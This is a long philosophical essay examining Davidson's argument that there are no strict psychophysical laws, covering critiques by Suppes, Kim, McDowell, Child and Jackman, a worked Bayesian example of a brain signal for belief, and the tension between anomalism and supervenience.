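The words "each phase" matter because interpretation never reaches a point where all the evidence is in. Suppose that on Monday a colleague asks a man whether there is life on Mars, and he says yes, so she credits him with the belief. On Tuesday he remarks that nothing lives anywhere but on Earth. She could accuse him of contradicting himself. Then she learns that he grew up near Mars, a small town in Pennsylvania, and had taken her question for a joke about how quiet it is. She now says that he did not believe on Monday that there was life on the planet, because this account makes better sense of him as a whole.

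If there were a strict law that anyone in neural state N believes there is life on Mars, and a scan found him in N on Monday, his colleague would have to choose between the law and her own judgement about what makes sense of him. If she followed the law, she would be putting a physical test above that judgement, and Davidson would say that she had changed the subject and was no longer talking about belief. If she kept to her judgement, the law would have an exception.

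The argument can be set out in steps.

1. Nothing has attitudes unless they form a largely rational pattern, and the content of each attitude depends on its place in the pattern.
2. So anyone who ascribes attitudes must be ready to revise earlier ascriptions when new evidence makes a different pattern more reasonable overall, and new evidence can always arrive.
3. Principles of another kind, such as the transitivity of length, guide the ascription of physical states. Reasonableness is not among them.
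4. A strict law linking a physical kind with a kind of attitude would allow physical evidence alone to settle which attitude a person has.
5. Ascriptions settled in that way would no longer answer to the ideal of rationality, so they would not be ascriptions of attitudes. (This is the step that falls short of proof.)
6. So there are no strict psychophysical laws.

Davidson wrote that nothing he could say about the irreducibility of the mental "deserves to be called a proof", and contrasted his case with a theorem in logic about truth. The disclaimer covers his whole argument, but it matters most at step 5. Jackman summarizes the argument in three lines: the ideal of rationality constrains mental predicates, it does not constrain physical ones, and therefore no lawlike statement relates the two. In this short form the inference looks weak, because temperature and length also have different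 constitutive principles, yet physicists can state how much a steel rail lengthens as it warms. The argument therefore has to depend on something particular to rationality, and Jaegwon Kim, John McDowell and the Oxford philosopher William Child each later tried to say what it is.

The Monday scan raises another doubt. Perhaps a correct law would have given the right answer on Monday, because a man thinking about Pennsylvania would not have been in state N. His colleague's change of mind then corrects a mistake about Monday, and people often correct mistakes about law-governed things. Davidson can resist this only if a person's attitudes are nothing more than what the best overall interpretation would ascribe. He did hold something like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his denial that there is any "underlying mental reality whose laws we can study" in isolation from interpretation.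 *Mental Events* offers little reason to accept this to readers who think of beliefs as inner states that interpreters merely detect.

### Many translations

Just before he concludes that there are no strict psychophysical laws, Davidson mentions W. V. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation. Quine held that two translation manuals could both fit everything a group of speakers says and does, yet translate some of their sentences differently, with no fact making one manual right and the other wrong. This thesis can look like Davidson's real argument, because if all the physical facts leave open what a person believes, it seems that no physical law could determine it.

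Davidson thought the irreducibility comes, again, from the need to revise, and not simply from there being several equally good schemes. If that were the only obstacle, we could pick one arbitrarily, as we pick Celsius over Fahrenheit, and ascribe attitudes by it from then on. But the right manual to pick would have to be acceptable in the light of all possible evidence, and nobody is ever in a position to choose that one.

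The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two reasons why indeterminacy could not show that there are no strict psychophysical laws. First, it would not rule out laws that run from the mental to the physical. If one scheme says that a man has belief A, another belief B and a third belief C, there might still be three strict laws, each leading from one of these beliefs to the same arm movement. Second, Davidson regarded the best-understood rival schemes as different notations for the same facts, so a law could mention whatever the schemes have in common.

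### Suppes's objection

Patrick Suppes, a philosopher who also worked in mathematical psychology, had run experiments on decision making with Davidson in the 1950s. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985) agreed that psychology does not reduce to physics but rejected Davidson's way of distinguishing them. *Psychology as Philosophy* contrasts the open, holistic domain of the mind with a closed, deterministic physics. Suppes replied that physicists commonly study systems that are open, indeterministic and holistic. Measuring a quantum system disturbs it, so even if closed systems exist, nobody will ever observe one. In one theory of gravity, a certain field is nowhere zero, so nothing can be isolated from it. Quantum events are also not too small to matter to a mind, since the eye is sensitive to something close to a single quantum of light.

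Davidson had little to concede on indeterminism, because he had allowed strict laws to be probabilistic from the start. He had also written in *Mental Events* that physical theory shares the interdependence found among attitudes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 1995 he described all systems of measurement as holistic. Openness is more complicated. The solar system is open, but whatever disturbs it from outside is also physical, so physics can describe it, whereas psychology has no terms of its own for a fainting fit. Davidson could therefore say that physics is a closed theory even if physicists study open systems. But this sets physics apart from every other science, as he more or less admitted. In his replies to comments on the 1971 talk, he granted that biology might be open in the same way. A 1987 essay, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004),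 puts the "big distinction" between physics and all the other sciences.

Suppes also claimed that psychology already has serious statistical laws. In one model of learning, a child either has or has not grasped a concept, and on each trial she has a probability c of grasping it. Until then she answers correctly with probability p, and afterwards she is always right. Her probability of a correct answer on trial n is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹. If p is 0.5 and c is 0.2, it starts at 0.5, rises to 0.6 on the second trial and reaches about 0.8 on the fifth. Suppes had applied the model to children learning elementary mathematics, and he argued that it concerns real beliefs, since their teachers meant them to learn and remember what they were taught. The model gives exact probabilities, but it has no term for fevers, and a child who runs a fever on the third trial will not follow the curve. By Davidson's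 standard, it is therefore a hedged law.

Suppes also complained that Davidson's essays prove nothing in detail and give few hints about how to formalize the arguments. Suppes was right, and Davidson nearly admits this in his own disclaimer. Since Suppes has ruled out openness, indeterminism and holism as marks of the mental, the case against strict laws has to rest on rationality alone.

In the 1987 essay Davidson conceded that we rely on our own norms whatever we study, including physics, but he argued that in explaining an action we identify the beliefs, the desires and the action as things that answer to those norms. If three rods seem to violate the transitivity of length, a carpenter concludes that one has warped, not that it has made a mistake. A woman who finds that her preferences run in a circle, however, has gone wrong by a standard she herself accepts, and she may well want to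 change them.

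## Later versions of the argument and their weaknesses

Even if we have to interpret the woman at the notice as largely rational, a strict law might still connect each belief we attribute to her with a state of her brain. Jaegwon Kim, John McDowell and William Child each tried to explain why there could be no such law. Kim and McDowell published their explanations in the same 1985 volume of essays on Davidson, and Child published his in 1993. In later papers, Davidson also argued for this conclusion from a different premise, that mental words pick things out by their causes and effects.

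### Kim: necessary principles and contingent laws

Kim's argument starts with the logical connections between beliefs. Suppose someone believes that the bridge is closed, and that if the bridge is closed, the ferry is running. Anyone who credits her with these two beliefs will also credit her with believing that the ferry is running. Kim thought this connection was necessary, meaning that nobody could have the first two beliefs without the third. Physical laws, by contrast, are contingent, meaning that they are true but could have been false. Gravity, for example, could have been weaker than it is.

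Write p for "the bridge is closed", q for "the ferry is running", and B(p) for "she believes that p". The rational principle is then:

- R: B(p) & B(if p then q) → B(q)

We now assume, in order to refute it, that a strict law, called a bridge law, matches each of these beliefs with a kind of brain state that occurs exactly when the belief does.

- B(p) ↔ N₁
- B(if p then q) ↔ N₂
- B(q) ↔ N₃

If we replace the beliefs in R with the matching brain states, we get a statement that contains no mental words:

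- F: N₁ & N₂ → N₃

We can also start from F, put the beliefs back, and get R. Kim's argument then runs as follows.

1. R is necessary, because nothing counts as belief unless it largely respects such principles.
2. F is a physical law, so it is contingent.
3. If the bridge laws held, F would explain R, and R would explain F.
4. Whatever a contingent law explains is itself contingent, and whatever a necessary principle explains is itself necessary.
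5. So R would be contingent, which contradicts premise 1, and F would be necessary, which contradicts premise 2.
6. So there are no strict bridge laws.

The most damaging objection is that Davidson could not accept R, because it is a strict law stated entirely in mental terms and he denied that there are any such laws. Steven Yalowitz, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a contradiction shows only that one of the assumptions is false, so Davidson could just as well reject R as the bridge laws. R also seems to have exceptions. The entry in *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Mind* mentions distraction, inattention and fatigue, any of which could keep the woman from drawing the conclusion.

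Kim would reply that R is a norm about what she ought to believe, whereas Davidson denied only strict laws that describe and predict. But if R is only a norm, it does not predict which brain state will follow N₁ and N₂, and the substitution fails. Kim himself says that we would never ascribe the first two beliefs without the third, which is a prediction about what people believe.

A more promising repair is to hedge R to say that necessarily, other things being equal, someone with the first two beliefs has the third. In 1997 Yalowitz argued that this removes the conflict, since F would then have exceptions too and rationality would no longer determine what brains do. He now concludes in his encyclopedia entry that this objection fails because it confuses a rule that has exceptions with one that could have been false. The hedged R allows for a tired woman who misses the conclusion. But it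 still rules out a world in which people with the first two beliefs generally lack the third without explanation, which a contingent law of the brain could not do.

The substitution is also weak, because if the bridge laws are contingent, replacing beliefs with brain states in a necessary truth may not produce another necessary truth. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and the number of planets is eight, but the number of planets is not necessarily greater than seven, since there could have been six. The derivation of R from F has the same problem. Kim needs it to be the case that if brains had worked differently, and N₁ and N₂ had occurred without N₃, people would have had the first two beliefs without the third. But the bridge laws might also have failed in that case. N₁ would then no longer go with believing that the bridge is closed, and R could still be true. The encyclopedia calls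 the question too complex to settle. Someone who believes in psychophysical laws has no obvious reason to grant that those laws would still hold if brains worked differently.

The Oxford Handbook entry puts Kim's idea in terms of standards. Reasonableness plays no part in the physical standards for ascribing brain states, and a bridge law would extend those standards to belief. A scanner using them might then ascribe to the woman beliefs that made no sense together. Brian McLaughlin, Noa Latham and Evan Tiffany have replied that, for all anyone knows, psychophysical laws might preserve the rational connections between beliefs. An electronic calculator shows how this could happen, since it displays correct sums even though the laws governing its circuits are not about arithmetic.

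Even if all of this could be answered, the argument might cover too little. *Causation in the Argument for Anomalous Monism* (Yalowitz 1998) distinguishes bridge laws from laws of succession, under which one kind of event follows another. A strict law that rain at a window leads to a belief about rain would be a law of succession. Davidson had to exclude such laws before he could conclude that Ana's change of belief is a physical event, but Kim's substitution works only for bridge laws.

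### McDowell: rationality as an ideal

The rationality in Kim's argument is mostly deductive logic. McDowell's notion is broader. It includes the principle of continence, that one should act on one's judgement of all the relevant considerations, and the principle of total evidence, that one should accept the hypothesis best supported by everything one knows. It also covers what is worth wanting. McDowell thought that someone might hope to find physical counterparts for deductive relations between beliefs, but would find this much harder for the wider sort of judgement.

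His argument can be set out like this.

1. An interpreter makes sense of people by a standard of rationality that covers evidence, action and value as well as logic.
2. Our present grasp of that standard can be mistaken or incomplete, and we cannot tell in advance how we will need to correct it.
3. So no fixed set of principles captures what rationality requires.
4. Ascriptions of attitudes answer to the standard itself, however well or badly we grasp it.
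5. So no strict law, which would have to be fixed once and for all, can link attitudes with physical states.

Suppose a man gives blood for free, then refuses when the clinic offers to pay. An observer might think him irrational, since he was willing to give and he likes money. She may later see that payment would turn his gift into a sale, and that this is a good reason to refuse. McDowell would say that she has learned something about what can count as a reason, as well as something about the man. He holds that there is always "a gap between actual current conception and ideal structure".

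Yalowitz thinks McDowell has gone beyond Davidson here. The colleague in the Mars example changed her mind after learning where the man grew up, but her standards stayed the same. Davidson also holds that anybody with beliefs is already committed to the principles that constitute belief, so these cannot include principles we have yet to discover.

Even if McDowell is right about rationality, the more serious difficulty is that steps 1 to 3 concern what people ought to think and do, whereas a psychophysical law would predict what they will think and do. Even if no code could determine when a gambler ought to stop, a law might predict exactly when a tired gambler will carry on, because people don't always do what they ought. McDowell accepts that they don't. He holds that explaining an action by reasons shows it as what ought to happen, or close to it, whereas a physical explanation shows an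 event as an instance of how things generally go. Yalowitz replies that this describes a style of explanation. It doesn't guarantee that people mostly act as they should, which Davidson's constitutive ideal of rationality requires, and it doesn't rule out a strict law about what they do. The parts of McDowell's case that contrast reasons with brute physical fact are also in Kim's.

### Child: context and complexity

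Child relied on the generalizations that people actually use to understand each other.

1. These generalizations are rules of thumb. Applying one to a particular case takes so much detail about the context that no universal statement could include it all.
2. People have no fixed ends that they pursue in every choice, and no fixed values, such as simplicity or scope, that they always try to maximize in deciding what to believe.
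3. So the principles of rationality do not determine, in every case, what a person should think or do.
4. So the physical facts cannot settle which attitudes a person has by way of a strict law.

Principle R can illustrate step 3. Suppose the woman reaches the quay and finds the ferry tied up for the winter. She can no longer reasonably believe both that the bridge is closed and that the ferry runs whenever the bridge is closed. The principle requires her to give up at least one of these beliefs, but it doesn't settle whether she should doubt the notice or what she had heard about the ferry. An interpreter who relied on the principle alone would not know which belief to ascribe to her now.

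The strict law behind a struck match would also have to include a vast amount of context, which is a problem for Child's version. If people's ends change over time, a psychological law could include those too, for example by applying to someone who wants, at that moment, to get home more than she wants to stay dry. Such a law would be very long, but so would the one about the match. Yalowitz objects that Child treats the context as impossible to eliminate from psychology without explaining why. The Oxford Handbook entry adds that decision theory, game theory and the theory of how evidence confirms hypotheses already codify parts of rationality. Child could reply that these are only parts, but he would need a reason to think that the rest will never be codified, and his critics don't find one in his work.

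The encyclopedia suggests a better reason to think that principles of rationality have exceptions, which is that they compete. Davidson accepted the principles of continence and total evidence, the rules of logic, and Quine's principle that people should change as few beliefs as possible when the evidence goes against them. Nobody has time to satisfy all of these, since a juror who checked every inference she had ever made, for example, would never reach a verdict.

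Two other philosophers have argued that it can sometimes be more reasonable to break one of these principles than to follow it. Alison McIntyre discusses weakness of will, which is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Suppose a man decides after hurried thought that he should sign a contract, and then can't bring himself to do it. If he made a mistake in his reasoning, he may have been more rational in not signing. Marcia Baron has defended some self-deception. For example, someone who thinks better of a difficult relative than the evidence allows may treat him more generously.

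If the principles have no correct ranking, none of them can determine without exception what a person should do. Davidson never settled whether they have one. In 1985 he said that nobody could give a complete list of the principles, but his work on decision theory suggests that they do not conflict at the ideal limit. In any case, conflict among the principles shows only that they are hedged. To conclude from this that there are no strict psychophysical laws, we would have to put the hedged principles into Kim's argument, which brings back the problem with substitution.

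### Causally defined concepts

In papers from 1987 onwards, Davidson often gave a version of the argument that does not mention rationality. People define some things by their causes. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, so a burn from a lamp is not sunburn even if a doctor could find no difference in the skin. Davidson thought attitudes were similar, because which belief a state is depends partly on its causes and effects.

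1. Mental concepts are causally defined.
2. Strict laws do not use causally defined concepts.
3. So strict laws do not use mental concepts.

Davidson supports premise 2 by arguing that people use causal concepts to pick out the factors that interest them, as when someone says that the notice made the woman turn back. Such an explanation is useful because it is selective, but being selective also means it has exceptions, whereas a strict law cannot leave anything out. In 1987 Davidson called explanations by reasons "in some sense low-grade" compared with those of the hard sciences.

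This argument is valid, and it excludes laws of succession as well as bridge laws. But Davidson never argued for premise 2. Yalowitz finds similar views in Bertrand Russell and Quine, who both wanted a mature science to do without the notion of cause. He also notes that Davidson himself used the word "causes" when he once wrote out the form of a strict law. Electric charge seems to be a harder problem. Physicists identify charge by the forces that charged things exert and undergo, which looks like a causal definition, and charge appears in the best candidates we have for strict laws. Defenders of premise 2 have to explain how charge differs from sunburn.

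The more common complaint is that the argument doesn't single out the mind. Geologists define igneous rock by how it formed, from molten material, so the argument excludes igneous rock from strict laws too. Yalowitz accepts this. He thinks mental concepts are unfit for strict laws because they serve an interest, and rationality is just the particular interest they serve. Brink replies in *The Role of Normativity and Rationality in Establishing Mental Anomalism* (2012) that this misses Davidson's point. A geologist could replace "erosion" with a complete physical description and still be explaining why the cliff collapsed. If someone replaces the woman's reasons with a physical description of her brain, Davidson thinks they have changed the subject, because they are no longer explaining what she did as something it made sense to do.

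Brink seems right about what Davidson meant, but says the aim is to interpret his argument rather than defend it, which leaves open whether it succeeds. Yalowitz holds that the charge of changing the subject applies only to bridge laws, because only they could tempt anyone to replace a mental description with a physical one. A law that rain at a window leads to a belief about rain keeps the word "belief", so it doesn't change the subject. The encyclopedia suggests that rationality may answer a separate question, why we should keep using mental concepts when strict laws have no place for them.

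### Jackman's dilemma

Kim, McDowell and Child all appeal to the constitutive ideal of rationality. Jackman argues in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws* that this phrase can mean two things, and that Davidson's argument fails on both readings. Jackman imagines a device, the cerebroscope, that describes anybody's brain states in as much detail as we like. Suppose researchers find that whenever it detects a certain state, @, the person believes that rhubarb is nourishing. Then it detects @ in a man who could not reasonably believe this, given his other beliefs. As with the scan in the Mars example, Davidson would not attribute the belief to him, and would conclude that the correlation was never a law. In the same way, if every small wooden tower we had seen was a rook, we could still come across one that was not, because rooks are defined by how they move.

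On what Jackman calls the robust reading, the ideal includes everything we should consider rational. People should be consistent, draw all the consequences of what they believe, follow the evidence and want the right things. No physical theory seems likely to capture all that. But people fall short of it all the time, and they could hardly do otherwise. Checking 100 independent beliefs for consistency with a truth table would mean going through 2¹⁰⁰ rows, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion rows a second. So a conflict between @ and some remote consequence of the man's other beliefs is little reason to deny that he believes rhubarb is nourishing, since he may not have noticed the conflict. If that is right, we do not have to adjust our ascriptions to fit the ideal, although Davidson's argument says we must.

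On the minimal reading, the ideal includes only the inferences that every mind makes. We would have to reject a cerebroscope reading that violated this ideal, but a physical system could satisfy it. Brian Loar proposed fifteen logical constraints of this kind, one of which is that anyone who believes not-(p or q) believes neither p nor q. He thought that the brain's functional states could obey the same constraints. A functional state is defined by the role it plays, just as a door can be locked whatever its bolt is made of. A cerebroscope built to detect such states could never report a belief that violated the minimal ideal, because the constraints help define those states.

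Jackman concludes that Davidson needs the ideal of rationality to be robust when he says that it has no counterpart in physics, and minimal when he says that ascriptions have to conform to it. Davidson's defenders might look for something in between, such as the weaker reading of charity, which tolerates errors that the interpreter can explain. This fits how people interpret each other much better than the robust reading does. But nobody has shown that a physical system couldn't be organized to be mostly rational, with explicable lapses, so the weaker reading seems to face the same objection as the minimal one.

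Davidson has a better reply to Loar. Functional states are causally defined, and generalizations about them have exceptions. For example, a locked door will stay shut unless somebody takes an axe to it. Loar's constraints may mirror rationality, but a stroke can disrupt the mechanism that follows them, so laws linking functional states with beliefs and their effects would probably have to allow for exceptions. That would preserve the conclusion that there are no strict laws of this kind, but Davidson would have to attribute it to the causal definition of functional states instead of to rationality.

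### How much each version establishes

Yalowitz objects to nearly every version that the feature it relies on either does not distinguish the mental from the physical or does not exclude strict laws. Matches are complex too, and rocks, like beliefs, are causally defined. McDowell's ideal may be peculiar to the mental, but it bears on what people ought to do, and a strict law could still predict what they will do. Kim's contrast between necessary and contingent truths does separate reasons from physics, but his argument against strict laws begins by assuming a strict law. In the 1998 paper, Yalowitz assumes that there is no compelling argument from rationality.

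*The Other Explanatory Gap* agrees with the critics that Davidson's argument fails, and defends a weaker claim about what we can understand. Psychophysical laws may exist, but if they do, we cannot see how or why merely mechanical events in a brain give rise to states that are subject to norms of reason. If this is right, a reliable law linking @ with beliefs about rhubarb would puzzle us, but a researcher could still use it.

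The argument from causal definition establishes the most if its second premise is true, because it would rule out every strict law containing mental terms, which is what Davidson's derivation of monism requires. The hedged form of Kim's argument comes next. It would show something special about belief, but it excludes only bridge laws and depends on a doubtful substitution. Child gives good reason to think that our everyday generalizations about each other are hedged, which few people would deny, but little reason to think that nobody could make them strict by adding physical detail. McDowell's version establishes the least about laws, even if he is right about rationality.

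The versions also differ in what they cover. Kim and McDowell argue from the standards for ascribing beliefs to anything at all, so if their arguments work for people, they also work for any system we can interpret, whatever it is made of. The argument from causal definition applies even to rocks. Child's second premise, though, is about human beings, and it would not fit something that pursued one fixed aim in every choice, as a chess program might pursue winning. If we rely instead on competition between norms, the argument needs only reasoners with too little time to satisfy them all, which include human beings and any physical system that has to decide before a deadline.

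## What the denial of strict laws still allows

A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, although some falls bring no storm and no meteorologist could list every reason why. Those who argue that brain science has no bearing on belief don't treat neural evidence the same way, because no strict law ties a brain state to a belief. Davidson himself did not dismiss such evidence, and *Mental Events* gives grounds for rejecting their argument.

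### Rough generalizations

Davidson granted that when mental events of one kind have usually accompanied physical events of another, this is often good reason to expect further cases to follow "roughly in proportion". So a pairing that has held nine times in ten should lead us to expect it again more confidently than one that has held six times in ten. He noted that people may treat such generalizations as only roughly true, state them as probabilities, or protect them with generous escape clauses. He supposed that most practical knowledge, and most science, is of this kind.

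Davidson wrote that if, by an absurdly remote chance, we stumbled on a true psychophysical generalization with no exceptions, we would have "no reason to believe it more than roughly true". A researcher who uses a brain state as evidence needs to believe only that such a generalization is roughly true.

Rough generalizations also support claims about particular causes. Suppose patients who take a certain drug usually come to believe that someone is following them. When a man who has just taken it starts to believe this, his doctor has good reason to say the drug caused his belief. On Davidson's view, she also has reason to think some precise law covers the case, though not one about beliefs.

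In a 1993 paper, *Thinking Causes*, Davidson answered critics who thought he had cut the mental off from the physical. Shagrir, in *Supervenience and Anomalism are Compatible*, quotes his reply that it was "not even slightly plausible" that the two lacked any important general causal links. Davidson added, "I have always held that there are such connections." These connections are hedged laws, and people relied on them long before neuroscience existed. Anyone who sees a lorry approaching a pedestrian whose eyes are open assumes the pedestrian believes a lorry is coming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes scientific work on minds and brains as refining this framework.

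Jaegwon Kim replied in the same volume that Davidson could not allow hedged psychophysical laws while denying strict ones. As Nick Fitz and Derek Gumm (2010) report in *Anomalous Monism*, Kim held that a hedged law is a strict law with some of its conditions left unnamed. "Other things being equal, people in brain state N believe that the bridge is closed" would then mean that there is some condition C such that everyone in N believes it whenever C holds. If so, there is a strict psychophysical law to be discovered. Davidson could answer that the strict law behind a case of N need not mention belief, just as the strict law behind the lighting of a struck match need not mention matches. Kim could still insist that C would guarantee the belief if it included enough conditions, and Davidson's own doctrine of supervenience makes this hard to deny.

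According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim also argued that if the constraints on ascribing attitudes are as different from those in other sciences as Davidson thought, there should be no lawlike psychophysical generalizations at all, strict or hedged. Shielding belief from findings about neural networks would require this stronger claim, but it is very hard to believe. How much a customer has drunk is some guide to whether he believes he is fit to drive. If Davidson's argument implied otherwise, we would have good reason to reject it. But the argument allows hedged generalizations because, unlike strict laws, they can be set aside when a different interpretation makes better sense of the person.

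### A signal that appears nine times in ten

An invented example can show how much evidence a hedged connection provides. Suppose researchers study 200 drivers on a road leading to a river. They watch where each driver goes, ask why, and conclude that 100 believe the bridge is closed and 100 do not. They then scan the drivers' brains and find a certain signal in 90 of the believers and 20 of the others.

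Now a new driver arrives. Before scanning her, the researchers think it as likely as not that she believes the bridge is closed. Among 1,000 drivers like her, they would expect 500 believers, 450 of them with the signal, and 500 others, 100 of them with the signal. Of the 550 drivers with the signal, 450 would therefore be believers. Bayes's theorem gives the same result, writing B for the belief and S for the signal:

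P(B given S) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

If the researchers find the signal, the probability that she believes the bridge is closed rises from 50 to about 82 per cent. If they don't find it, the probability falls to about 11 per cent, since only 50 of the 450 drivers without the signal would believe it. These results also depend on how common the belief is among drivers. If only one in ten held it, finding the signal would raise the probability to one in three.

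This reasoning does not require a strict law. Researchers can use it even if they have no idea why 10 of the original believers lacked the signal and 20 of the others had it.

### Where the 90 and the 20 came from

Before the researchers could count how many believers had the signal, they had to decide by interpretation who the believers were. They counted a driver as a believer if he turned round at the notice, headed for the ferry and said that the bridge was shut, but not if he turned round because he had left his wallet at home. They told these cases apart by fitting each driver's words, actions and other attitudes together into a reasonable pattern, and could not have done so using the scanner instead.

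If the researchers sorted the drivers wrongly, their figures are wrong too. Suppose they learn that 30 of the 90 believers with the signal had really turned back to avoid a toll, and had mentioned a closure only because it sounded less stingy. Moving these 30 to the other group leaves 70 believers, 60 of them with the signal, and 130 others, 50 of them with the signal. Starting from even odds, finding the signal now raises the probability of the belief to only about 69 per cent, although the scans themselves have not changed.

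Interpretation can also outweigh the signal in a single case. Suppose a driver has told her passenger that the bridge is open, has paid the toll, and is driving towards it at full speed. The researchers might put the chance that she believes the bridge is closed at 2 per cent. Finding the signal would raise this to about 8 per cent, and they would reasonably conclude that she is one of the people who have the signal without the belief.

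Sometimes the signal will rightly lead the researchers to reconsider what someone believes. If a man says that the bridge is open but has the signal, an interviewer has reason to question him further, and she may find that he was joking. She then changes her mind about what he believes because the new account makes better sense of what he says and does. The signal prompted her questions, but it counted as evidence only because of earlier interpretations, and later ones can reduce its weight.

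Brain scans might one day overrule interpreters, much as thermometers came to overrule touch. People could trust the earliest thermometers only because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot and cold, yet we now trust a thermometer over a hand that has just been in iced water. So calibrating an instrument by some method doesn't mean that method can always overrule the instrument. To explain why interpretation always can, Davidson needs his further claim that the ideal of rationality controls every phase of ascribing attitudes. Physicists, by contrast, could stop consulting people's hands and still be studying temperature. The claim that interpretation can always overrule a signal is therefore only as strong as his argument from rationality. It is much harder to doubt that researchers need interpretation to calibrate the signal in the first place.

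A signal like this could also help locate a particular mental event in the brain. Drew Leder argued that nobody could have evidence that a particular mental event is a particular neural event without first identifying kinds of mental event with kinds of neural event, because only a comparison of many cases can distinguish identity from coincidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that how people discover an identity is a separate question from whether there are psychophysical laws. Hedged correlations already give investigators cases to compare. If the signal usually starts when drivers read the notice, then when it starts in one driver, investigators have some reason to look there for her change of belief.

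### Supervenience

In 1970 Davidson added that the mental is "in some sense dependent, or supervenient" on the physical, meaning that two events cannot be alike in all physical respects and differ in some mental respect. He borrowed the word "supervenient" from the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who had used it for the relation between ethical and natural properties. If two acts are alike in their circumstances, motives and effects, for example, it makes no sense to call only one of them wrong. The Oxford Handbook entry compares the relation to a picture made of ink dots, whose shape cannot change unless the dots change.

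Supervenience seems to bring strict laws back. Take a complete physical description, P\*, of the woman at the notice at the moment when she believes that the bridge is closed. If mental differences require physical differences, anyone else who fits P\* must have the same belief:

P\* → believes that the bridge is closed

This conditional has no exceptions, because P\* leaves out nothing physical that could make a difference. If strict physical laws also lead from the complete state of things at noon to P\* at ten past five, the state at noon guarantees that she will have the belief at that time. Yet according to Davidson's third principle, nobody can predict mental events by strict laws.

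Davidson held that what people think depends partly on their surroundings and their past. Two people with identical brains could mean different things by "water" if they had learned the word from different liquids. This would rule out a strict law leading from a brain state alone to a belief, but not the conditional, because P\* can include a person's surroundings and past. A harder case is a creature that springs into existence by chance as a perfect physical copy of someone. Davidson thought it would have no thoughts, because it had never learned anything. But he also insisted, in a passage Shagrir quotes, that the two differ "even in the physical world", in their causal histories. If histories count as physical, the copy does not fit P\* and so is no exception to the conditional.

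### Truth and spelling

Davidson used an analogy from logic to argue that one thing can depend on another without being definable in terms of it. His example is a formal language, L, that can express some arithmetic and describe the spelling of its own sentences. Adding the predicate "true in L" makes a larger language. Two sentences of L with the same spelling cannot differ in truth, so truth in L supervenes on spelling. Each true sentence also has a spelling that identifies it. But Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of L applies to all and only the true sentences of L.

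The proof assumes that there is such a formula, T, and derives a contradiction. We can then construct a sentence S in L that is true if and only if T does not apply to S. If S is true, T fails to apply to a true sentence. If S is not true, T applies to a sentence that is not true. Either way, T does not do what we assumed, so there is no such formula.

In the analogy, spelling stands for the physical and truth for the mental. Each true sentence has its own spelling, just as Davidson thought in 1970 that each mental event had its own physical description. But no formula about spelling defines truth. In 1993 he argued that this example proves that supervenience without reduction is consistent, and that anomalous monism is therefore consistent too.

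Davidson warned readers not to push the analogy too far, because he had no proof like Tarski's. The two kinds of irreducibility also differ, since no formula of L picks out exactly the true sentences of L, but Davidson allowed that some long physical description might happen to fit exactly the people who hold a belief, such as the belief about life on Mars.

The analogy also doesn't help with the conditional about P\*. Although no formula defines truth in L, "Any sentence of L spelled '2 + 2 = 4' is true" has no exceptions, and there is a similar statement for every other true sentence. These statements have the same form as the conditional that leads from P\* to a belief. So Tarski's theorem shows that supervenience doesn't require a definition, but it doesn't rule out strict one-way conditionals.

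### Can Davidson keep both?

In 1993 Davidson pointed out that the same mental change may come with different physical changes in different events. That is true, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it only increases the number of strict conditionals, because different complete physical states each guarantee the same belief.

He also said that he meant what Kim calls weak supervenience, which compares individuals only within the same possible world. The conditional about P\* might then be true by accident, like the statement that everything red in a certain room is edible. But weak supervenience allows that, had things been different, someone who fitted P\* might have believed nothing at all, which hardly sounds like dependence. Philosophers often credit Kim with the dilemma that weak supervenience is too weak to capture dependence, while strong supervenience, which compares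 individuals across all possible worlds, brings back strict laws. Brian McLaughlin, in *A dilemma for anomalous monism*, argues that this dilemma is false but that a related one raises a serious, unresolved problem for the theory.

William Child and others have replied that the conditionals would be useless for prediction, because a state as detailed as P\* is unlikely to occur twice. The encyclopedia objects that any strict law must be enormously detailed, and that the conditional would still strictly explain the belief. The Oxford Handbook entry gives a better version of the reply. It says that a law must be confirmable by its instances, and a statement with only one instance can't be confirmed this way. This fits Davidson's account of laws. It also distinguishes the conditional from the strict laws of physics, since physicists can work out what a unique arrangement of matter will do from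 general equations they have tested on other arrangements. Nobody has general equations that lead from arrangements of matter to beliefs. This reply may well show that the conditional is not a law in Davidson's sense, but anyone who gives it concedes that the physical facts settle what the woman believes.

Cynthia and Graham Macdonald suggested that strict psychophysical laws may exist so long as nobody can state them and so use them to make predictions. This is the weakest reply. As the encyclopedia says, it makes the anomalism of the mental depend on human ignorance, like calling one's choices free because one doesn't know what they will be. Davidson's derivation of monism also requires that no such laws exist, whether or not anyone can state them.

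Davidson suggested in *Thinking Causes* that supervenience holds only other things being equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly anyone has explored this option, though it might be fruitful. It is hard to say what the other things could be. For the drivers' signal, they might include a fever or an odd upbringing, which a fuller physical description could include. But P\* already covers everything physical. If two people fit P\* and only one of them believes that the bridge is closed, nothing physical explains the exception, and supervenience as Davidson stated it in 1970 is false. The qualification therefore suits the partial correlations that researchers find, but not complete physical states.

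Shagrir proposes that supervenience limits what an interpreter may say at any one time. In his example, Mary sees Frank watching soccer while another channel is showing baseball, and concludes that he prefers soccer. She must then say the same of any physical duplicate of Frank in the same circumstances. If she later learns that his remote control was broken, she may decide that neither Frank nor his duplicate preferred soccer, although the physical facts about them have not changed. Supervenience holds before and after she changes her mind, but she never has to treat a pairing of physical state and preference as final.

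This proposal fits Davidson's picture of interpretation well, and the researchers revised their figures for the drivers in the same way. But if Mary has simply discovered that Frank never preferred soccer, then his complete physical state was paired with the lack of that preference all along, and a strict conditional linking the two is true. To avoid this conclusion, Shagrir needs Davidson's disputed claim that there is no mental reality apart from what interpreters would ascribe.

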